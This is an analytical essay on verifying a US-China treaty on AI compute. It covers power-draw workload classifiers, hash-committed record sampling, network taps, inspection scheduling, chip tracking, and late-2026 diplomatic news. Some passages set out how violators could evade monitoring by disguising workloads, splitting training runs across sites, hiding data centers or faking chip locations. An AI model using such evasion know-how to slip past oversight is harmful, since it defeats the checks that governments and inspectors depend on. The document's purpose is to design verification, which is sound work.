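The simplest rule would limit training, in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Lawmakers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 American executive order also required reports above a threshold, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

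A treaty could turn such a threshold into a ceiling. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 290,000 chip-days. A data center with 3,000 chips would need more than three months to finish the run, but one with 100,000 chips would need less than three days. An inspector who came on a random day each month would have about a one in ten chance of being at the larger data center during the run.

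The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule they are checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an American nonprofit), gives examples of rules the United States and China might agree on. The table lists three of these examples, along with a compute limit.

| Rule | What the inspector has to establish |
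|---|---|
| No training run above a limit | How much computation went into one model |
| Developers report every model during and after training | Whether any model is missing from the reports |
| Operators run only approved models | Which model produced a given output |
| No use for listed purposes, such as fraud | What the output was for |

Cankaya expects that totals, such as the share of computing time spent on training, would reveal little about compliance with the last three rules.

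A fixed limit on training also becomes less effective over time. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take 1.2 × 10²³ four years from now, and 36 of the chips in the example could perform that many in a hundred days. Developers can also get better results from a smaller model by using more computation for each answer. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, which makes violations smaller and harder to find, or regulate inference as well.

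### The same chips for permitted and prohibited work

Nuclear inspectors can treat a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent as suspicious because few civilian uses require it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material. An operator can switch a chip from permitted to prohibited work without changing the hardware.

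The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that arms control is hardest when a technology's civil and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely to tell similar uses apart, and when the technology is widespread, a close look exposes a great deal that the treaty doesn't cover. AI chips seem to meet both conditions. But whether two uses look alike depends on the instrument, and some workloads that a visitor can't tell apart differ clearly in the electricity they draw.

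### Telling training from other work

In each step of training, a chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward part. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together and stop to exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second.

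*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that companies renting out computing power could work out the type and amount of a customer's computation from non-confidential data, most of which they already have. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification that protects customers' privacy as an open question. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only for clouds whose operators cooperate.

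Four studies from 2026 tested methods meant for operators who may not cooperate. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from sensors built into the chips. The operator's own software reports these readings, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore used a probe that an inspector could own and control, clamped around a chip's power cable. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data.

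*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but didn't need examples of prohibited work, because its program learned the pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured power at the building's supply instead of at the chip, and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run.

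| Study | What it measured | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' built-in sensors | 98.2% accuracy | Nine chip models |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip for 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | One chip |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | One chip, one small model |
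| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility for 5 minutes | At least 96% of undisguised training detected; 1% false alarms | Simulated data |

Disguising a workload lowers accuracy, which fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. However, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) think cloud providers could probably detect workloads that developers had rearranged to escape regulation. If 43 percent is the chance of detection and the monitor runs all the time, that is still more than twice the 20 percent in the earlier example.

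False alarms may be the bigger problem. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, although the single alarm observed is far too few to estimate the rate. The inspector can reduce the number by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many at once. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, an average of 0.3 chips in a group of 1,000 would be giving one at any moment, and ten at once would practically never happen by chance. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and a new kind of lawful workload could set off all 1,000 together.

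A meter on the building with a 1 percent false alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results of successive windows, which reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. An inspectorate that restarted this test every day at 200 sites would investigate about 110 false alarms a year, which seems manageable.

Those figures come from a model of a data center, and the part that represents inference has not been compared with measurements from a real one. Large batches of lawful inference and a chip's own power controls can both produce a rhythm like that of training. The facility method also looks only for synchronised training within a certain range of rhythms, so its results don't cover other ways of training.

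Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. In a test with one faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes of training and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. She can expose this kind of fault, though not every kind, by running a job she knows to be training. The working monitor flagged all such training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent of it.

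Detecting training is not enough to check the first rule in the earlier table. Many data centers train models lawfully, so the inspector also needs to know whether a run is above the limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper bound on the hidden computation that a power record allows. In the facility study, they conclude that power measurements limit the amount only weakly if the operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

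### Cloud providers as inspectors

When customers rent chips, the provider is already on site and could inspect every day. RAND has analysed detection by providers as a game. According to Ansari's summary, RAND adds another possible signal, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is the main operation in AI work. RAND also notes that customer identity checks don't depend on a compute threshold, so they would still work if the threshold became outdated.

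A figure in the analysis shows the limits of an ordinary electricity meter. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses 2.4 million a day, so such a run would account for 0.15 percent of its consumption. An inspector could not see the run in the total, so she would have to look for the pattern of training.

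A provider also has different incentives from a treaty inspectorate, because reporting a violation may lose it a large customer and frighten others away. In the one-site game, an inspector who disliked discovering violations faced twice as many. If a provider loses more by exposing a customer than by leaving the customer alone, it has no reason to look, however good its instruments are. A government that relies on providers would need to make missed violations expensive for them, for example through fines, and would need a way to find out what they missed.

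### Sampling the records

An inspector can require a record of every job and check some of the records later, instead of trying to catch a prohibited job while it runs. The operator must not be able to alter the records once he knows which ones she will check. He can guarantee this by sending her a hash of each record as the work takes place, while keeping the record itself. A hash is a short code calculated from the record's contents. Any change to the record would change the hash, but nobody can work out the record from the hash. Weeks later, she picks some hashes at random and he has to produce the matching records.

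If 1 percent of the records are prohibited, each random pick has a 99 percent chance of missing them. An inspector who picks 300 records misses them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so she has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Share of records prohibited | Samples for a 20% chance of detection | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 29 |
| 1% | 23 | 299 |
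| 0.1% | 224 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2,232 | 29,956 |

Cankaya and colleagues point out that the number of samples doesn't depend on how much traffic the data center handles. This is correct if the violation makes up a fixed share of the records, but a violator usually needs a fixed amount of computation, just as the thief needed four cans of plutonium however many others were in the store. That amount is a smaller share of the records at a larger data center. Suppose each record covers one chip for one hour. At a data center with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations makes up about 0.8 percent of a year's records, and about 380 samples would find it with 95 percent probability. If better methods cut the run to 1.2 × 10²³ operations, the inspector would need more than 30,000 samples. She should also sample hours of chip time rather than files, since a file may cover anything from a second of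 work to a month.

Sampling is much weaker at detecting violations of rules about use, because a single request for help with a weapon could be one record in billions. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which an auditor checks each record with a probability of 10 percent. She will almost certainly select at least one of fifty bad records, but if there is only one bad record, she has only a 10 percent chance of selecting it.

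These probabilities also assume that the inspector recognises every bad record she samples. If she recognises 80 percent of them, 300 samples give her a 91 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. If she recognises 10 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent.

An inspector would check a record by running the same computation again and comparing the results. Two honest runs don't always match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of records are misreported, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them. By the same arithmetic, if 0.1 percent of honest records fail the check by accident, 3,200 checks at an honest site have a 96 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the inspector needs a check that fails for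 no more than about three honest records in a million.

Cankaya calls this a problem of attribution, because a failed check could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. As with other false alarms, the inspector can neither ignore such failures nor treat each one as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on steps for deciding whether a failure was a malfunction or malicious. The draft doesn't specify those steps, although deterrence depends on them.

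Even perfect sampling covers only existing records, so, as Karamuk and colleagues warn, it can't show that the operator left nothing out. The physical measurements may be most useful for finding such omissions. If a current probe shows that a chip was heavily used for an hour when the log lists it as idle, the inspector has found a gap without identifying the job. Kimpson's method likewise requires only a mismatch with the declared work. The detection probabilities of the two checks don't add together, because a violator will choose the violation that is less likely to be caught. If the inspector detects 95 percent of falsely described jobs but only 60 percent of unrecorded ones, she should plan on a detection probability of 60 percent.

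### From chips to cables

In 2023, before the present designs, Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into each AI chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that each snapshot came from a training run he had reported. If a prohibited run had used 1,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would also need a usable snapshot from the time of the prohibited run, and they would have to trust the chip that saved it. Kimpson and colleagues object that such mechanisms depend on hardware under the operator's control.

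The 2026 proposals move the recording from the chips to the cables. Cankaya and colleagues would put a device called a network tap on every link between the data center and the outside world. The taps would calculate hashes of all the traffic, and the inspector would receive only the hashes, any of which she could challenge later. The operator would then feed the matching data into isolated computers inside his own facility, which would repeat the computation and check the result against the rules. In Cankaya's version, an operator who can't produce the data fails the challenge, so withholding evidence is itself penalized.

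Neither side should be able to steer the choice of records, and Karamuk and colleagues have built software for this purpose. The owner of private data registers its hashes with several independent servers. A public network issues a new random number every three seconds, and one issued after the registration determines the sample. The owner may register only once per audit, so he can't keep drawing until he gets a harmless sample. Registering 100,000 items takes a fifth of a second of computing. In 630 trials, all servers that accepted the same registration selected the same random number. The researchers designed the software for private AI tests, and nobody has yet reported using it on the logs of a large data center.

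| Component | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classifying workloads in cooperative clouds | In use or ready for use |
| Random sampling of registered records | Working software |
| Current probe on a chip | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Power meter that recognises training | Simulation |
| Network tap for a whole data center | Design only |
| Tamper-resistant counter of operations on each chip | No working prototype |

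Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months. A full system would take longer, because it also needs the isolated computers and a reliable way of repeating AI computations. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing data centers and cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Counters on the chips are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are generally the least mature.

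A tap on a data center's outer links records what enters and leaves, so it can't directly reveal a job whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the operator from secretly getting the results out, and suggest more taps on the internal network as a further defence. Their design doesn't cover undeclared data centers.

Inspectors still have to visit under this plan, but now to confirm that every cable passes through a tap and that nobody carries the results out on a disk. Cankaya proposes monitoring the entrances and the tap cabling continuously, and inspecting the optical components at random. An inspector can do this kind of work on an ordinary visit, since a cable that bypasses a tap is a physical object she can find.

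### Keeping the operator's secrets

A data center may hold a company's most valuable models, along with private conversations from millions of customers. A thief could use a copied model immediately, so even rare inspections could do serious harm if one led to a theft. An operator who has never broken a rule therefore has good reason to object to inspections.

In Cankaya's design, no confidential data leave the building, even in encrypted form. The inspector sends a challenge in and gets a short verdict back. But a computer has to read the files to reach the verdict, and governments can't easily agree on one that they both trust. A manufacturer can hide a fault in a chip where even an electron microscope is unlikely to find it. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple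 devices.

Each side would therefore bring its own computers, and no verdict would be released until the computers agreed on it. Glass fiber splitters, which contain no electronics and are easy to examine, would give the operator a copy of everything the inspector's equipment sends. The inspector's computer could still leak information through false disagreements, but only one bit at a time. A thousand of them would carry about as much information as 125 characters of text, and the parties would agree to limit disagreements to far fewer than that.

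An inspector could also use the power measurements to spy on AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have recovered models' structure and weights from physical signals of this kind. A slower instrument would probably reveal less, and the inspection may not need a fast one. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, and the facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose needs only two readings a second.

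The operator would also have to accept some monitoring on behalf of customers who never signed the treaty. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers possible challenges in the United States under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. A cloud company might count as an agent of the government if it had no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. Usage figures may have less protection than encrypted content, which favours checks based on power or chip-hours. But these checks reveal the least about what a model was for, so a rule against particular uses would be the hardest to enforce without reading what customers wrote.

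## How could inspections be divided among many legitimate data centers?

The instruments described so far work at one data center at a time. An inspectorate with a few teams also has to choose which data centers to visit, and the number on its list depends on the treaty's registration threshold.

### How long is the list?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. The estimate covers data centers of every kind. Most had little to do with AI, which used less than a fifth of the industry's electricity according to another estimate the paper cites.

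Chip counts are more recent, and chips are closer to what a treaty would limit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

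Dividing 16 million by the registration threshold gives the largest number of sites that could be on the list. The last column of the table uses the earlier example's assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Most sites there could be | Time for a site of that size to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 | 3 days |
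| 20,000 | 800 | 14 days |
| 5,000 | 3,200 | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 290 days |

The real numbers are lower because the biggest sites hold many times the minimum. But lowering a treaty's threshold from 100,000 chips to 5,000 could still increase the number of listed sites from dozens to many hundreds.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the largest share, around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. An inspectorate could therefore get most of its list of data centers from five companies. The remaining 29 percent is still about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 900 clusters of 5,000.

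The inspection list has to be based on who owns the chips rather than on which developers are best known. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Together with xAI, they probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors who tracked only those three companies would miss at least three quarters of the total.

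All five of the big owners are American, which makes equal quotas awkward. New START gave each side 18 inspections a year, which suited two countries with similar arsenals. But if the United States had 150 registered data centers and China had 50, ten visits a month per side would let American inspectors cover 20 percent of the Chinese sites each month, while Chinese inspectors could cover less than 7 percent of the American ones. The imbalance may grow, because President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

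### When a visit detects one violation in five

In the earlier 200-site example, the inspectee could gain 4 at each of 5 large sites, 1 at each of 20 medium ones and 0.1 at each of 175 small ones. The penalty was 4 everywhere, and a visit detected 80 percent of violations. That detection rate is generous for a data center, where a visitor without access to past records may see very little. The next table shows what the same allocation rule requires if a visit detects only 20 percent of violations.

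| Sites | Detection probability needed | Coverage if a visit detects 80% | Coverage if a visit detects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 large | 50% | 62.5% | impossible |
| 20 medium | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 175 small | 2.4% | 3% | 12% |
| Visits a month | | 13.5 | 41, without the large sites |

Deterring violations takes about 21 visits across the small sites and 20 across the medium ones. Inspections cannot deter a violation at a large site, because a violator who was certain to be inspected would still gain 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4.

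The inspector's next step depends on whether she faces one state or many companies. If 200 companies own the sites and decide separately, her 41 visits deter 195 of them. If one government controls all the sites and needs only one violation, the same 41 visits achieve nothing, because the government will use a large site for its violation anyway. She should then visit only the five large sites each month, since the government gains less from even an unvisited medium site (1) than from a large one (2.4).

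If each visit had an independent chance of detecting a violation, four visits a month to each large site would detect 59 percent of violations, which is enough to deter them. But a computation that leaves nothing to see will escape all four visits. Raising the penalty from 4 to 16 would also deter violations, if governments could threaten it credibly. The most promising remedy is probably better inspection equipment at the large sites only. If a visit detected 80 percent of violations at those sites and 20 percent elsewhere, about 44 visits a month would deter violations at all 200 sites.

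### Splitting a run over several sites

The cases discussed so far each involve a violation at one site. Developers can already divide a training run between data centers, as Google did with its Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart describe a violator who spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. They suppose this could cost 30 percent more than a run at one site, which a determined government could easily afford. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that such runs will lose very little efficiency, and concludes that rules and inspections would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

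Splitting a violation across sites raises the risk of detection by giving the inspector more places to find it, but also lowers the risk by leaving less to find in each. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for real instruments. They assume 200 equal sites and 20 visits a month, so each site has a 10 percent chance of a visit each month.

| Sites used by the violator | Detection probability of a visit | Chance of escape |
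|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% |
| 10 | 80% | 43% |
| 10 | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% |

If a visit is just as likely to detect a tenth of the run as the whole of it, splitting is a serious mistake. If the detection probability falls from 80 to 4 percent, splitting halves the risk. In general, let c be the coverage of each site and d_k the detection probability of a visit when the violator uses k sites. Splitting helps him if

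(1 − c d_k)^k > 1 − c d_1.

When coverage is low, this is roughly the same as k × d_k < d_1, so he gains if, for example, using ten sites cuts the detection probability at each site by more than a factor of ten.

When the inspector visits more sites, the violator starts to gain from splitting his activity at a higher detection probability. If she visits all 200 sites every month, he gains from splitting over ten sites once the detection probability at each falls below 15 percent, compared with about 8 percent if she visits only 20. This is because catching him at three sites does her no more good than catching him at one, so some of her extra chances to catch him are wasted.

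The number of visits needed for deterrence changes just as much. If the penalty is four times the gain, deterring a violator takes a 20 percent risk of detection. Creating that risk takes 50 visits a month if the violator uses one site. If the violator uses ten, it takes 6 visits when a visit to one of those sites still has an 80 percent chance of detecting the violation, and 110 when that chance is 4 percent.

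Which case applies depends mainly on the instrument. Suppose the inspector picks 16 records at random at each site she visits. If a violator's run takes up 10 percent of one site's records, it has an 81 percent chance of being in her sample there. If he spreads the run over ten sites, it takes up 1 percent of the records at each, and the chance falls to 15 percent. Because that is less than a tenfold drop, spreading the run lowers his chance of escape from 92 to 86 percent. He therefore does better to stay at one site, and this holds in general when the inspector takes random samples of complete records.

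A power meter measures the whole building's electricity use, so inspectors can detect training only if its pattern stands out from the other loads. A job that uses half of a site's electricity may be obvious, while one that uses a twentieth may be undetectable. An inspectorate that relies on meters should therefore test them on small jobs in busy buildings before it decides how to divide its visits.

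Routine inspections have no chance of detecting a violation at sites below the registration threshold, so a violator who can split his run will split it until each part fits in an unregistered site. The threshold has to be low enough to make this impractical. With a threshold of 5,000 chips, a violator who wanted to use 100,000 would need more than 20 unregistered sites, all exchanging data with one another. With a threshold of 1,000, he would need more than 100.

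### Sites that nobody has declared

A violator can also leave a site off the list, as Iraq did with its enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding such sites as a separate task from accounting for the work at known ones. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could fairly easily hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. The state could put the chips in an existing data center, or perhaps power them with a naval reactor.

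Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start there. Tracking chips would also leave most ordinary data centers alone, including those that run a government's classified networks. Harack and colleagues also build their proposals around chips, because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit training, and it would also rely on chip tracking.

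The inspectorate would need a complete starting list of chips, compiled from owners' declarations, visits and factory records. It would then have to check that the chips stay where they should be. Inspectors can count them during visits and leave cameras behind, which requires no new technology. Alternatively, the time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world could show roughly where it is, but a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those responses.

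The sampling formula for cans of plutonium also works well for chips. Suppose a register lists 16 million chips, and a violator has secretly moved 5,000. The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the owners to show her those chips. She needs to sample about 7,400 to have a 90 percent chance of including a missing chip, and about 700 for a 20 percent chance. A team could count 7,400 chips in a few weeks, although the chips would be spread over hundreds of buildings.

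Innocent losses undermine this result. If owners scrap or misplace one chip in a thousand without recording it, 16,000 chips will be missing, and the sample will turn up about seven of them. The inspector can't tell these from the 5,000 the inspector is looking for. Owners would have to keep the remains of every broken chip, or at least the part with the serial number. A statistical estimate of the world's total is even less helpful, because a 1 percent error amounts to 160,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in two days.

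The register also has to include the chips that a state makes itself. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was building its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A system that follows only American exports would miss Chinese-made chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. A violator can also rent chips in a third country. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such arrangements on 16 November, but export rules are not inspections, and a treaty would need the third country's cooperation.

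People are another source of information. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six ways to verify an agreement. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the probability that ten people all keep the secret for a year is 90 percent. If a run needs ten insiders at each of 20 sites, that probability falls to 13 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against split runs, which are the hardest for a power meter to detect. But a government would choose its most loyal engineers and watch them. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement, less robust than their six main methods. Satellite images may show a new power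 line or cooling plant, but not chips in an existing building.

An inspectorate must also decide how much effort to spend on finding hidden sites. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it can pay for 40 units of work a year. Each unit spent on declared sites has a 3 percent chance of detecting a violation there, and each unit spent on finding hidden sites, through chip tracking and the other methods, has a 1 percent chance of detecting one.

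| Units for declared sites | Units for hidden sites | Risk to a violator at a declared site | Risk to a violator at a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 46% | 18% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% | 26% |

As under the allocation rule, the inspector should make the two detection risks equal by spending three quarters of her effort on the less effective search. If the penalty is four times the gain, this is the only split in the table that deters cheating. An equal split leaves the risk of detection at hidden sites just below the required 20 percent.

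Hiding a data center again uses up some of the violator's gain, which helps the inspector. If it uses up half, she can deter both kinds of violation by putting about 18 units into the search instead of 30. But if each unit had only a 0.1 percent chance of finding the data center, all 40 would give her just a 4 percent chance. She should then look for a better search method before putting more effort into the current one. Scher and Thiergart make essentially this argument for chips.

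### How much time does the inspector have?

If an inspector can recognise a prohibited run only while it is going on, she has to arrive before it ends. The next table shows how often she has to visit a site, at random times and with perfect instruments, for a 20 percent chance of arriving during a run of 10²⁵ operations.

| Chips used at the site | Length of the run | Average time between visits |
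|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 3.6 years |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 8.5 months |
| 20,000 | 14 days | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 13 days |

These intervals would be manageable if they stayed the same, but the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, a rate Scher and Thiergart also give. Suppose a treaty is meant to prevent a particular capability, and reaching it now takes 58 days on 5,000 chips. A year from now it would take 19 days, and in three years about two. To keep the same chance of catching a run, the inspector would have to triple the frequency of her visits every year, going from one every eight and a half months to one every ten days over three years. Scher and Thiergart add that progress could be faster still once AI systems do much of the research.

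An inspectorate can't keep tripling its staff, so it needs evidence that outlasts the run, such as stored records that the operator can't alter. An inspector who arrives six months after the run can then still find the violation, and the violator still faces the penalty. The interval between visits hardly matters for deterrence in this case, provided the violator cares as much about a penalty in six months as about one today.

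He may not, because by that time he has a finished model, which may help him withstand sanctions or even make other governments afraid to impose them. If the penalty would have been four times his gain and the model lets him avoid half of it, the detection probability needed to deter him rises from 20 to 33 percent. Late detection also can't undo the violation. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can put it back under seal, but a state can keep a copy of a model on a disk somewhere else.

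To stop a run before it ends, someone has to act within days. In the nuclear case, governments may take weeks or months to respond, and a run on 100,000 chips would be over before they first met. The treaty could settle the response in advance, for example by requiring the operator to suspend a suspicious job until inspectors have cleared it. Letting the monitoring equipment stop the chips itself would be even faster, but then a false alarm, or a hostile government with access to the equipment, could shut down a legitimate data center. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that can both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

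### Monitors on site and inspectors at the door

If equipment records continuously, inspectors do not have to arrive on the right day. A monitored site has 100 percent coverage, so a violator's risk of being caught equals the monitor's probability of detecting a violation. The classifier that recognised 43 percent of its best-disguised workloads would fall just short at the large sites in the 200-site example, which need a detection probability of 50 percent.

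Monitors are expensive compared with visits. The designer of one such system hoped to keep its cost below 1 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. If a data center has 100,000 chips at 30,000 euros each, 1 percent is 30 million euros, which would pay for 600 nuclear verifications at the IAEA's average cost. An inspectorate with a budget like the IAEA's could hardly afford this for a few hundred sites. Operators would probably have to pay, and 1 percent might seem acceptable to them if they could not run the chips otherwise.

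Inspectors would still have to visit sites to check for tampering with the monitors, such as a cable that bypasses a tap. The same allocation rule applies to these visits. If a visit detects 80 percent of tampering, the 200-site example returns to its original form, and 13.5 visits a month are enough to make tampering unprofitable at every site, including the five large ones.

An inspectorate can also make a site less useful to a violator. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of limiting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's short answers but not the large amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. If this reduced the gain from a violation at a large site from 4 to 0.1, the site would need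 3 percent coverage, like a small site, instead of 62.5 percent. This may not work for long, because researchers are developing ways to train models with much less communication, which would also make split runs easier.

Combining methods raises the chance of detection further. Baker and colleagues propose six that they describe as largely independent: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence. If each had only a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have a 74 percent chance. But a government that can keep its staff silent would probably defeat the last three together. If those three count as one, the combined chance falls to 59 percent, which is still enough for a large site.

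Not all of this equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. According to Scher and Thiergart, adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips would take one to three years, and replacing them with more secure chips would take two to five. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computations can't be verified now but could be after five years of serious effort. An agreement that started sooner would have to begin with visits to count chips, cameras at the doors and protection for people who report violations.

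### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

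VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what the channel might carry. One likely subject is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but each government decides what to declare, and the channel gives the other no way to check it.

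Bessent's stated aims for the November talks in Shenzhen went a little further and included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After meeting Xi there, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

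In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed an accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed on dates for some of its terms, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same date the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance. An auditor whom the company hires, and could presumably replace, has some of the cloud provider's reluctance to discover a violation. The dated terms cover the behaviour of models, not the location of chips or the size of training runs.

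The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work on its premises, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match this. Such evaluators could learn more about a company's models than a treaty inspector could on a short visit. But these are promises by two developers that mostly rent their chips, and a foreign government has no right to send the evaluators or read their findings.

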